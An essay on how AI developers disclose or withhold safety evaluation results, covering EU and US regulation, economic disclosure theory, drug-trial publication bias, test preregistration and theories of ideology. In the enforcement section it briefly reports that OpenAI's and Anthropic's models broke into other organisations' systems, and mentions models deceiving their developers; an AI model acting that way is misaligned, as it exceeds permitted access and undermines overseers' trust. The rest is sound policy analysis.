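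In Europe, the Code lists not retaliating against whistleblowers only as one of several examples of a healthy company culture. The AI Office has a confidential tool for reporting suspected breaches, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, offers stronger protection. Under certain conditions, it protects people who go public after the authorities have failed to act, or when the public is in imminent danger. A European employee who knows of a withheld biological result may therefore be able to take it to the press legally, which SB 53 doesn't provide for.

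### Enforcement so far

The AI Office can request documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It first used these powers in the last week of August 2026, when it sent developers two sets of questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the questions to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

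One set of the Commission's requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests to Euractiv but did not name the companies. The public therefore can't tell which developers the Commission is asking about their safety tests.

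Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but according to Mätzler, these were headed "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about how much compulsion the Commission used. For certain AI systems, companies don't have to answer a simple request, though they can face a fine for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to require documents. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. The Commission was still reviewing replies in October, according to the news site Arab48.

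The requests came a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cyber breach once they know their model was involved. It is less clear that California's law covered the attack. If a break-in injures nobody and causes no catastrophic damage, the law covers it only if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

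There has been less time to enforce the state laws. New York's duties begin in January 2027 and the Illinois audits a year later. California's Attorney General can already sue, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for these companies. For a developer with annual turnover of $50 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times that maximum. A developer that expected to lose customers over a test result might lose less money by paying California's fine than by publishing the result.

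### The White House Accord and federal override

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could adopt all three without publishing any evaluation results. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit noted, so it gives the public no right to see what the auditors find.

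The federal government has also tried to limit state regulation. When New York first passed its law, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) linked it to the dispute over whether federal rules should override state ones. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't itself repeal state laws, so the outcome depends on the courts and Congress. The draft Great American AI Act would override many state laws, but DLA Piper notes that it would also require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors, which would extend outside audits beyond Illinois. How much the public learned from those audits would depend on the final text.

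Federal agencies may be able to block some disclosures without a new law. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If an agreement under the White House's voluntary testing framework counts as such a contract, its confidentiality terms could prevent California from requiring publication. The European Code allows a developer to redact even the copy it gives the AI Office when national security law requires it. US officials could therefore keep a developer's cyber results from both the Californian public and the European regulator by classifying them.

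## What the public can infer from results chosen for it

Disclosure laws leave developers plenty of room to withhold results, so outsiders often have to judge a model from an incomplete report. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows a product's quality and can choose not to disclose it. According to the unraveling argument, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981, a rational buyer assumes the worst when a seller says nothing, and a seller who expects this discloses everything. The argument fails for AI evaluations mainly because outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has a result to hide, so developers can gain by withholding bad results.

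### Why silence should give a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can print the number on the box or leave it blank. Lying is pointless, because buyers can count the apples later and hold the seller to the label. Suppose every number is equally likely and buyers pay for the number they expect.

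1. If every seller left the box blank, buyers would expect the average, 50 apples.
2. A seller with more than 50 would get a better price by printing the number, and so prints it.
3. Buyers realise that blank boxes now hold 50 apples or fewer, and expect 25.
4. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples now gain by printing the number too. Buyers' estimate for a blank box falls to 12 or 13.
5. The process continues until only sellers with empty boxes have no reason to print a number. A blank box then means no apples.

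Vague labels fail in the same way. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. Grossman showed that this reasoning holds even for a single seller who will never meet the buyer again and so has the most to gain from misleading them.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal any of his data but can't falsify it. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism". Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown.

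In Milgrom's model, the buyer knows how many pieces of data the salesman has, but readers of an AI developer's report usually don't know how many tests the developer ran. Suppose a report describes five independent tests, none of which found a dangerous ability. If the developer ran only those five, the report is strong evidence of safety, because an AI with an even chance of showing such an ability in each test would pass all five only 3% of the time. But if the developer ran 20 tests and reported the best five, the same AI would pass at least five more than 99% of the time. Milgrom noted that one could model the amount of data as random and impossible to verify, but did not pursue the idea.

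Grossman also considered products whose quality is too costly to prove, such as cars. The seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns instead, and buyers will doubt the quality of a product without full coverage. An AI developer could promise to pay for any harm its model causes. But no company could compensate all the victims of a pandemic, and the victims might never be able to prove that a model had contributed to it.

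### When a seller may have nothing to disclose

The unraveling argument depends on three conditions. Buyers must be able to verify what the seller discloses. Disclosure must cost the seller nothing, so that silence affects the seller only through what buyers infer from it. Everyone must know that the seller has the information.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers explanations for why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not the company's future earnings if released. One explanation drops the third condition. If investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast, silence could mean bad news or no news, so their estimate of the company's value falls between what each would imply. Managers with news worse than that estimate can stay silent because investors can't distinguish them from managers with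 no news. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) call this the "benefit of doubt".

The apple example shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose 80% of sellers have counted their apples, and the rest have to leave their boxes blank. Buyers should then expect about 31 apples in a blank box, and a seller who has counted fewer than 31 will leave the box blank too. If only 20% of sellers have counted, buyers should expect about 47, just below the overall average of 50. A seller with a nearly empty box therefore loses less by staying silent when fewer sellers are likely to have counted.

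Dropping the second condition also protects silent sellers. Suppose all sellers know how many apples are in their box, but printing a label costs as much as ten apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples will leave their boxes blank, and buyers will expect a blank box to hold about ten. Some of those sellers have only moderately bad news, so buyers can no longer assume that a blank box is empty.

### Which conditions hold for AI evaluations

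Outsiders can verify some of what AI developers disclose, and European and Californian laws make it risky to invent a score. But a true score can still mislead if elicitation was weak, and most reports omit the details readers need to judge it.

Disclosure also has legal or commercial drawbacks, even for the verdict and the score, which are usually safe to publish. These drawbacks are greatest when the results are bad.

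Outsiders can't always tell whether a developer has results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have frameworks that commit them to testing for particular dangers, so readers can be fairly sure that these companies have biological and cyber results for a major model. They couldn't assume the same of DeepSeek in early 2025, when its report on V3 contained no safety evaluation. Readers should therefore be quicker to infer a bad result from OpenAI's silence than from DeepSeek's. This is unfair to companies that promise to test, and gives others a reason to promise nothing. DeepSeek's silence was still worrying, because the company may have released a model that nobody had tested.

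Even where all three conditions hold, unraveling works only if the seller loses something when people suspect the worst. A seller of apples does, because buyers will pay less for a box they suspect is short. But a dangerous AI model may harm people who never bought it, and a business that needs a coding assistant may pay the same price whether or not the model could help a terrorist. It can also be unclear which results a developer considers bad, since a high score on a cyber evaluation may alarm officials but attract customers.

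Silence is also uninformative when it covers good and bad results alike. Since CAISI stopped publishing in 2026, it has said nothing about any model, harmless or dangerous, so readers can't infer from its silence that a particular model did badly. AISI's silence is harder to interpret because the British government doesn't usually say which models the institute is testing.

### What silence is worth in numbers

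Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous and that a test correctly classifies 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. Suppose also that developers are equally likely to test dangerous and safe models, and that they publish every reassuring result and withhold every alarming one. The table shows what happens under these assumptions with 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous.

| | Developers test 80% of models | Developers test 20% of models |
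|---|---|---|
| Reassuring results, published | 592 | 148 |
| Alarming results, withheld | 208 | 52 |
| Models never tested | 200 | 800 |
| Models with no published result | 408 | 852 |
| Dangerous models among those | 184 | 196 |
| Chance that a model with no published result is dangerous | 45% | 23% |

In the first column, developers test 160 dangerous models and 640 safe ones. The test flags 144 of the dangerous models and 64 of the safe ones, for a total of 208 alarming results. Nobody tests another 200 models, 40 of which are dangerous. If developers withhold the alarming results, readers see no result for 408 models, of which 184 are dangerous.

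If *t* is the share of models that developers test, the chance that a model with no published result is dangerous is

0.2(1 − 0.1*t*) / [0.2(1 − 0.1*t*) + 0.8(1 − 0.9*t*)].

In a hypothetical where 20% of models are dangerous, the chance that a model with no published result is dangerous rises from 20% when nobody tests to about 69% when everyone does. Readers should therefore worry much more about silence in an industry that tests routinely. In practice, nobody knows what share of models are dangerous, and the share that developers test is also uncertain, so readers can't calculate a reliable figure for a real model.

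Each published result in this example is still informative and deserves considerable trust, because only 16 of the 592 models with reassuring results, or about 3%, are dangerous. But the published record as a whole gives a false picture of how often models fail, because every published result is reassuring even though 26% of the tests raised an alarm.

Individual results become less reliable if developers can repeat a test until they get the answer they want. If each developer ran the test up to five times and published the first reassuring result, about 9% of the models with published results would be dangerous. This assumes that errors in different runs are independent. If the test always missed the same dangerous models, repeating it would make no difference.

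### What a duty to announce tests would add

If developers had to announce that they had tested a model but could still withhold the result, readers could distinguish untested models from those with withheld results. A model with a withheld result would have a 69% chance of being dangerous, and an untested model would have a 20% chance. These figures would be the same whether developers tested most models or only a few.

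A duty to announce tests would also restart the unraveling. Once readers know that a test took place, withholding an alarming result leaves them as worried as publishing it would. Results vary in severity, so a developer whose result was only moderately bad would gain by publishing it, and readers would then suspect worse of those that stayed silent. Announcements could therefore lead developers to publish many results without a law requiring publication. An announcement would not reveal how to attack anything, though it might tell competitors that a new model was on the way.

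A developer could still claim that the test had been inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose test sometimes produces no clear answer. The seller reports high quality but stays silent about low quality, so buyers can't tell whether silence means low quality or an inconclusive test. If 30% of the tests in the example were inconclusive, for dangerous and safe models alike, the chance that a model was dangerous when its developer announced a test but published no result would fall from 69% to about 39%. Developers would therefore need to state in advance what would count as inconclusive, and report any test that was.

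The announcement duty might also discourage testing. Without it, a developer risks little by running a test, because it can publish a good result or withhold a bad one, and readers can't tell a model with a withheld result from an untested one. The duty would make bad results harder to hide and make developers that never test look better. In the first column of the table, readers' estimate for an untested model would fall from 45% to 20%. A developer that expected a bad result might therefore decide not to test. The announcement duty would work best alongside a duty to test, which the EU AI Act already imposes on developers of the most advanced models.

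Developers might also break the rule. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that companies with a legal duty to disclose still weigh the costs and benefits of obeying it, including the penalty if caught. If the fine is small and detection is unlikely, a company could profit by concealing both the test and its result.

Outsiders may sometimes discover later that a company withheld information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider investors who learn bad news from another source. If managers then release information showing that things aren't as bad as feared, investors can tell that the managers had been withholding it. Similarly, if an outside evaluator reported that a model was very dangerous and its developer replied with an older, less alarming test result, outsiders could tell that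 the developer had withheld that result.

### Readers who trust silence too much

Economic theory assumes that readers think carefully about why a result is missing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. One player decided whether to disclose private information, and another had to act with or without it. Informed players disclosed the information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was unfavourable. Those who withheld more tended to expect a milder reaction to silence, and their expectations were accurate on average.

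Without repeated feedback, many players in the receiving role were not suspicious enough of missing information. In the worked example, a reader who ignored silence would keep estimating a 20% chance of danger when the true figure was 45%. A developer that withholds alarming results benefits from that underestimate.

Readers of model reports might become more suspicious if they repeatedly learned what developers had left out, but most withheld results never come to light. A laboratory game is much simpler than reading a long technical report, though, and specialists who follow AI companies closely may be more sceptical than the players were. Ordinary customers probably aren't, especially if nothing in a long report suggests that anything is missing.

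### What selection did to the record on antidepressants

Medicine provides some of the best evidence of how selective publication distorts a whole body of research. This distortion, called publication bias, occurs when a study's findings affect whether it is published. It is usually hard to measure because nobody has a list of the missing studies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for new drugs because companies seeking approval must give it the results of all their mid-stage and late-stage trials, including those they never publish.

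In 2008, a group led by Erick Turner compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The files contained 74 trials. *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a later review, reports that the FDA judged the drug to have shown a significant benefit in 38 of them, and that 37 of those were published. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that results from 23 trials were unpublished, so 22 of the other 36 trials were among them. By the FDA's standard, about half of all the trials were positive, compared with 73% of the published ones (37 of 51).

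Some of the published articles also made results look better than they were. For all 12 drugs, the benefit over placebo was smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals, by amounts ranging from 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 41% for nefazodone. All the fluoxetine trials appeared in journals, so the exaggeration there presumably came from selective reporting within the articles. A complete list of tests would therefore not be enough if developers could still choose which figures to highlight.

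*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs, approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA's files contained 30 trials, 15 positive and 15 negative. Journal articles matched the FDA's assessment of all the positive trials but only seven of the negative ones. Six of the other eight were never published, and one article presented the remaining two as having significant results.

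Vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, had two positive trials and five negative ones, but only the two positive ones appeared in journals. A doctor who relied on the journals would have seen only positive results, while the FDA knew that most of the trials were negative.

Overall, journals still reported the newer drugs' trials more accurately than the older drugs'. They published 47% of the newer drugs' negative trials in a form that matched the FDA's conclusion, compared with only 11% for the older drugs. They exaggerated the older drugs' benefit by 0.10 on a standard scale of effect size and the newer drugs' benefit by 0.05, which was about a fifth of the 0.24 benefit in the FDA's data for the newer drugs.

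New rules introduced between the two sets of drugs required researchers to register trials from 2005 and, under a 2007 law, to report the results. These rules may explain part of the improvement, but the newer trials were also about three times larger, and larger trials may be harder to leave unpublished. Turner and colleagues studied only four newer drugs, all of one type, and looked at whether the drugs worked, not whether they were safe.

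Unlike drug companies, AI developers usually want a test to find nothing. But in both cases, the results the publisher prefers will be too common in the public record. The bigger difference is that Turner's group could read the FDA's reviews, whereas the reports that the European AI Office receives are confidential. The Office's staff could make a similar comparison and publish only the totals, such as how many alarming results were missing from public summaries, without identifying any company.

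### Do registered trials report fewer successes?

Registration means putting the plan for a study on a dated public record before starting it. This lets the public see when a study's results were never published. It also stops researchers from measuring many outcomes and later presenting the most favourable as the one they had meant to study.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements against heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. The US trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000.

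A fall this large is consistent with researchers having previously chosen their outcomes after seeing the data, but it doesn't prove that registration caused the change. Treatment for heart disease was also improving, so new drugs had less room to do better than ordinary care. The institute may have moved on to harder questions after answering the easier ones. The general requirement to register came only in 2005, five years after the study's dividing line. With 55 trials and no comparison group unaffected by the change, Kaplan and Irvin's figures can't separate these explanations.

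Turner and colleagues' list of the 30 newer antidepressant trials adds a little evidence. It gives registry numbers for 22, and journals published all of those but only two of the other eight. Among the negative trials, journals published all eight with a registry number and one of the seven without. But five of the six unpublished trials involved the same drug, so one company's decisions could account for most of the difference. Registration also didn't guarantee honest reporting, since the two negative trials that a journal article presented as significant both had registry numbers.

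### Registering AI evaluations in advance

An AI developer could register a test with a government institute or an independent body. Suppose it plans to test whether a new model can attack a practice network. Before the first attempt, it would file an entry like this:

| Item | Registered plan |
|---|---|
| Model | A named snapshot, without safeguards |
| Test | Ten attempts on a private practice network |
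| Minimum effort | 50 million tokens per attempt, with a standard set of hacking tools |
| Threshold | Three completed attacks |
| Inconclusive if | More than two attempts crash |
| Result due | 90 days after filing, or on release if that comes first |

The registry would publish the entry with its date and keep hazardous details sealed. It could delay naming an unreleased model to protect the developer's plans. By the deadline, the developer would have to publish the verdict and score, or explain publicly why it had not. Anyone could see which results were overdue, and whether the developer had changed its threshold after filing the plan.

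Registering tests would help restore the third condition of the unraveling argument, because readers would know that a test had taken place. They could also count the tests, so a developer could no longer present five good results from 20 registered tests as if it had run only five. The count would be reliable only if developers had to register every relevant test.

One objection to registering a fixed test plan is that AI tests change too quickly. A drug trial can follow one plan for months, while an AI team may change its prompts several times a day and discover halfway through a test that a new tool makes the model far more capable. If the plan forced testers to keep using the weaker method, they would underestimate the model, and registration would make the misleading result look official.

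The plan can be flexible. The entry above sets a minimum effort, so testers could add better tools or more computing power at any time, provided they record the change and report the results under both methods. Developers could also register only the tests they use to decide whether to release a model or use it widely inside the company. These are far rarer than everyday experiments, which would stay unregistered, and filing a short entry would take little time compared with running the test. If an urgent danger appeared, the developer could test for it immediately and file the entry the same day, marked as late.

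It is harder to stop developers from secretly running evaluations before they register them. A drug company can't easily hide a trial with hundreds of patients, but an AI developer can run a test privately in an afternoon. It could try several versions of an evaluation, find one that the model passes, and register only that one. The register would then show a plan, a threshold and a matching result in the right order, even though the developer knew the outcome before filing anything.

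A registry could require developers to disclose earlier attempts, so that hiding one would at least mean making a false statement. An embedded evaluator could check the disclosure against the company's records of computing use, because even a secret test has to run the model somewhere. Without such access, outsiders would still have to take the developer's word that the registered test was the first.

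## Whether institutions that serve a class or a state distort what counts as reliable

Critics of powerful institutions make two claims that are easy to confuse. The suppression claim is that these institutions keep true findings from the public. The standards claim is that they shape the rules for judging whether a finding is reliable, so that a false conclusion can pass every accepted check without anyone hiding anything. A registry can help detect suppression by showing that a test result is missing, but it can't show that a whole field trusts a bad test.

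Suppose a company sells a pesticide that causes cancer after years of exposure. If the company suppresses a study showing this, a leak or a lawsuit could bring the study out. Suppose instead that the company pays for most research on pesticides, and that toxicologists gradually come to accept 90 days as the proper length for a safety study. Independent scientists run honest 90-day studies, find no cancer and publish everything. A leak would not reveal the danger, because nobody has evidence of it.

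The sociologist Karl Mannheim made a similar distinction in the 1920s. He pointed out that someone who accuses an opponent of lying or hiding facts still assumes that both sides share criteria for settling the matter. The standards claim puts those criteria in doubt, which makes it harder to prove and to answer.

### Four arguments that power shapes belief

According to Eagleton's *Ideology* (1994), the French aristocrat Destutt de Tracy coined the word "ideology" during the Reign of Terror to name a science of ideas, and Napoleon helped turn it into an insult. The word is now often used critically, to mean a body of belief that misleads those who hold it and is widespread partly because it serves a dominant group.

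The classic argument comes from Marx, in *The German Ideology*, which he wrote with Friedrich Engels in 1845–46:

1. The class that owns the means of material production, such as land and factories, also controls the means of producing ideas.
2. People who lack those means mostly depend on the ideas of those who have them.
3. A class that wants to rule must present its own interest as everyone's.
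4. The prevailing ideas of any period are therefore those of its ruling class, and they look like universal truths.

The mechanism is ownership combined with a division of labour. Some members of the ruling class run businesses, while others make their living by developing the class's picture of itself. The two groups can become hostile to each other, but Marx expected this to end whenever the class itself was in danger. His example is a country where the king, the aristocracy and the bourgeoisie compete for power. Its thinkers declare the separation of powers an "eternal law", when it describes a temporary stalemate.

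Marx's argument explains why some ideas spread, but an idea can serve the class that spreads it and still be true. Marx himself accepted that a rising class is at first partly right to say it speaks for everyone. His argument also supports the claim that institutions suppress ideas better than the claim that they distort standards of evidence, since a publisher can reject a book without changing anyone's view of what good evidence is.

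Ownership doesn't explain why people who are free to disagree often don't. Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist imprisoned by the Fascists, worked on this problem in his notebooks. In *The Intellectuals*, Gramsci (1949) argues that a dominant group's role in production gives it prestige, which makes people trust it. He adds that each such group creates its own specialists, such as technicians, economists and lawyers, and tries to win over the established scholars. He concludes that most people consent to the group's leadership without being forced, while the state can coerce those who don't. He calls this leadership hegemony, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* explains as a process of "intellectual and moral leadership".

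Gramsci's mechanism relies on trust, which is often sensible. If a firm's bridges have stood for fifty years, people have good reason to believe its engineers about the next one. They have less reason to believe the firm about the health effects of its cement dust, but its prestige may lead them to believe it anyway.

The specialists can be sincere. According to Gramsci, scholars and clergy feel that they belong to an unbroken tradition and so regard themselves as independent of whoever is in power. The philosopher Benedetto Croce felt close to Plato and Aristotle, but he didn't hide his links with the senators Agnelli and Benni, both leading industrialists. An expert's sincere feeling of independence is therefore poor evidence that the expert is independent. Gramsci also says that the medieval clergy long monopolised philosophy, science and the schools. Such a group can teach people both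 what to believe and how to judge it, which brings his argument closer to the standards claim.

Mannheim extended the suspicion to every group, including Marxists, who had applied it only to their opponents. Max Horkheimer's critical essay *A New Concept of Ideology?* (1930) sets out Mannheim's reasoning. Mannheim held that people experience facts through categories that come from their group's position in society. Since he thought this was true of every group, he concluded that each group's view is partial and none is unconditionally valid. In his account, views become distorted because habits of thought can outlive the situation they suited. For example, a landowner whose estate has become a capitalist business still thinks of himself as a father to his labourers. He can no longer describe his own farm correctly, even though he isn't lying.

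Mannheim denied that this made all views equally good. He argued that some ideas still fit the reality of their time while others have become obsolete, and that a person who compares several partial views can understand more than someone who holds only one. He gave the task of comparing them to intellectuals who were relatively free of ties to any class.

The French philosopher Michel Foucault shifted attention from the contents of people's minds to the rules that institutions follow. In *The Discourse on Language*, his inaugural lecture of 1970, he observed that every society controls who may speak, about what and in which circumstances. That is mostly a point about suppression. A later interview deals directly with standards. The argument of Foucault, in *Truth and Power*, can be put this way:

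1. Every society has rules about which kinds of statement can count as true, which methods deserve respect and who has the authority to decide.
2. In modern societies, a few large institutions, such as universities, armies and the media, dominate the production of these statements, under constant economic and political demands.
3. Accepting a statement as true gives some people power over others. A psychiatric diagnosis, for example, can lead to a patient's confinement.
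4. The rules for separating true from false and the systems of power therefore sustain each other. Foucault calls this arrangement a "regime of truth".

His mechanism is productive as well as repressive. An asylum confines people, but it also gives doctors patients to observe, records to compare and posts to fill, and a new field of knowledge grows out of these. The institution mainly affects which questions experts learn to ask, and someone who looks only for hidden findings would miss this.

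Foucault explicitly uses "truth" to mean the set of rules, not the truths that people might discover by following them. His conclusion is therefore about what counts as true. Showing that nothing is true beyond what power leads people to accept would take another argument, which he doesn't give there. He also called his propositions suggestions for further testing. He had started with psychiatry partly because he thought that tracing the links between politics and a science like theoretical physics might be too complicated. The claim about standards is more plausible in fields where evidence is slow, ambiguous or expensive to repeat.

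### Objections to all four

The genetic fallacy is inferring that a belief is false from where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him while he was dozing by the fire. The source was unreliable, but benzene does have a ring structure. Likewise, a study that a tobacco company funded could be right.

The objection defeats anyone who says "industry paid for it, so it's false", but not a more careful critic. If an institution would have reached its conclusion whether or not it was true, its reaching that conclusion is no evidence that the conclusion is true, and people need to look for evidence elsewhere. A thermometer with its needle painted on at 20 degrees is uninformative in the same way. The room may be at 20 degrees, but the thermometer gives no reason to think so, because it would show the same figure in a freezer.

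Karl Popper made a different criticism in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), arguing that sociologists of knowledge had overlooked the most social aspect of science. They asked whether an individual could escape the prejudices of a class, and hoped that detached intellectuals might manage it. Popper answered that individual scientists are often biased, but that science doesn't depend on their being impartial because rivals criticize one another's work in public. He imagined Robinson Crusoe building a laboratory on his island and writing papers that happen to agree with everything scientists now accept. Popper denied that this would be science, since nobody could check Crusoe's results or correct his prejudices. Astronomers found that their timings contradicted one another, which led them to discover that each observer reacts at a slightly different speed. Popper granted that Crusoe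 might notice changes in his own reaction time and allow for them, but Crusoe would have no other observer's timings to compare with his own.

Popper also complained that the theory is shielded from refutation because a sociologist can dismiss any objection as a product of the critic's class, much as a psychoanalyst can treat a patient's disagreement as a symptom. He applied the method to its inventors too, suggesting that it suits intellectuals to believe that only they can rise above their social position.

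Popper's reply is strong against Mannheim but doesn't refute the standards claim. He accepted that a government could cripple science by suppressing criticism. He paid less attention to the possibility that critics who are free to speak all use a standard that an interested party helped to set. In the pesticide example, rival laboratories could check each other's 90-day studies for decades without finding the cancer.

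In "Belief, Bias and Ideology", which Eagleton reprints, and in later books on Marx, the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster objected to explaining a belief by the benefits it brings to a ruling class, because those benefits may be accidental. The belief that hard work leads to promotion suits employers, but workers may hold it because they see the people who were promoted and don't notice equally hard-working people who weren't. This ordinary sampling error would occur even if no employer benefited. Elster therefore demanded a mechanism that connects the interest to the belief. He also warned that wishful thinking often harms the wishful thinker, so a ruling class that fooled itself might well lose power because of it.

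Marx and Gramsci partly meet this demand by pointing to ownership and prestige. Foucault, who describes power as a "network", is much vaguer about who does what. An institution that pays for research can influence it in several ways that are easy to specify and check. It can design the study, hire scientists who already agree with it, stop funding those who find problems, or lobby the committees that write the rules of good practice. Only lobbying directly changes a field's standards, though the other methods may do so slowly, as the favoured scientists become the reviewers and teachers of the next generation.

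Critics have the same problem, since they also belong to a class, hold posts and have interests. Mannheim said that every view was tied to a situation, yet still believed that his own research would gradually uncover an overall meaning in history. In *A New Concept of Ideology?*, Horkheimer asks why that meaning shouldn't be another deceptive myth. Eagleton describes a more general version of the problem, in which a critic of a whole culture would need to stand outside it, which is impossible. He answers that critics can work from inside by exposing contradictions between a society's professed principles and its conduct. For example, a critic of the pesticide industry can accept toxicology and show that toxicologists normally require a study to last long enough for the disease to appear, but didn't in this case.

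According to the *Précis of Mannheim’s Ideology and Utopia*, Mannheim thought investigators could achieve a sort of objectivity by making their unconscious biases explicit. That is good advice, but people are bad at listing assumptions they don't know they have. Others are more likely to notice them, which is a reason to look for reliability in groups.

### Reliability as a property of how people criticise each other

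The American sociologist Robert Merton described the rules of such a group in 1942, when Nazi Germany was denouncing "Jewish physics". He identified four norms:

- **Universalism:** scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the nationality, religion or class of the person who makes it.
- **Communism:** findings belong to everyone, so scientists must publish them. Merton meant common ownership of knowledge and treated secrecy as its opposite.
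- **Disinterestedness:** scientists have to answer to expert colleagues, which discourages them from bending results for private gain. Merton did not think that scientists were unusually selfless.
- **Organised scepticism:** the community suspends judgment until it has examined the evidence, and nothing is exempt.

A state or company breaks Merton's second norm if it classifies its results, and the first if it accepts research only from loyal scientists. But scientists don't always follow the norms even when nobody interferes. Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks and found that many valued stubborn commitment to a theory, and some defended secrecy as protection against theft of their ideas. The norms also don't address an assumption that every sceptic shares.

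Helen Longino, an American philosopher, addressed that gap. She argued that evidence supports a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, and that different assumptions can make the same data support different conclusions. For example, finding no cancer after 90 days is evidence of safety only if cancer would have appeared by then. Values and interests can enter through these assumptions, so a community needs ways to bring them into the open. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she gives four conditions for doing this. The pesticide case shows how a community could fail to meet each one.

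| Longino's condition | How pesticide research could fail it |
|---|---|
| Public venues for criticism | No journal prints criticism of the 90-day rule |
| Uptake: people change their views in response to criticism | Journals print it, and toxicologists carry on as before |
| Publicly recognised standards, which are themselves open to criticism | Nobody will explain why 90 days is enough |
| Tempered equality of intellectual authority | The committee ignores critics who lack industry posts, however good their arguments |

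"Tempered" means that a community may give more weight to people who know more, but not to people who merely have more money or power. This is the hardest condition to apply, because a dominant group can define expertise as the kind of training it provides. Uptake is also hard to judge, because a community is right to ignore some critics, such as those who repeat an objection already answered. Counting how many members changed their minds therefore won't show whether the community listened.

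Sandra Harding, another American philosopher, doubted that criticism among similar people would be enough. She argued in the early 1990s that ordinary scientific method removes the biases on which researchers differ but leaves the ones they share. She called for "strong objectivity", under which researchers examine their own social position as critically as their data and start their questions from the lives of people whom the dominant institutions neglect. For example, a toxicologist who started with farmworkers would meet people who had sprayed the pesticide for thirty years, and might wonder why the studies stopped after three months.

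The farmworkers may be wrong about what made them ill. Harding's method is better at producing neglected questions than at answering them, and the answers still have to survive the kind of criticism Longino describes. The method also doesn't specify whose lives to start from when neglected groups disagree.

### Reviews of passive smoking

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study of why review articles reached different conclusions about passive smoking. Of the 106 reviews they collected, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Assessors who did not know who had written the reviews graded their quality. Barnes and Bero then checked whether each author had received tobacco industry money or taken part in activities the industry sponsored.

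| Authors | Reviews | Concluded "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| Without known ties | 75 | 10 (13%) |

Industry ties were the only factor associated with the conclusion after allowing for quality, peer review, topic and year. The odds of concluding "not harmful" were about 88 times higher for authors with ties than for those without. The estimate is very imprecise because there were so few exceptions (the 95% confidence interval runs from 16 to 476), but even the lower end is a very large difference.

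The figures don't show that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry could have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger and paid them to write. Elster would count changing minds and selecting doubters as different mechanisms, and they call for different remedies. But both increase the number of articles on one side, so they have the same effect on a reader of the literature.

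The figures also do not show that the industry distorted the field's standards. Most reviewers without ties reached the correct conclusion, so the evidence was available and scientists could still recognise it. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz found better support for the claim about standards in 2001, when they studied the internal documents of the tobacco company Philip Morris. The company had organised campaigns for "sound science" and "good epidemiology", partly to establish a rule that would dismiss any risk less than double the normal one as too weak to prove anything. Living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by roughly 20–30%, so the rule would have excluded every study of passive smoking, however large and careful.

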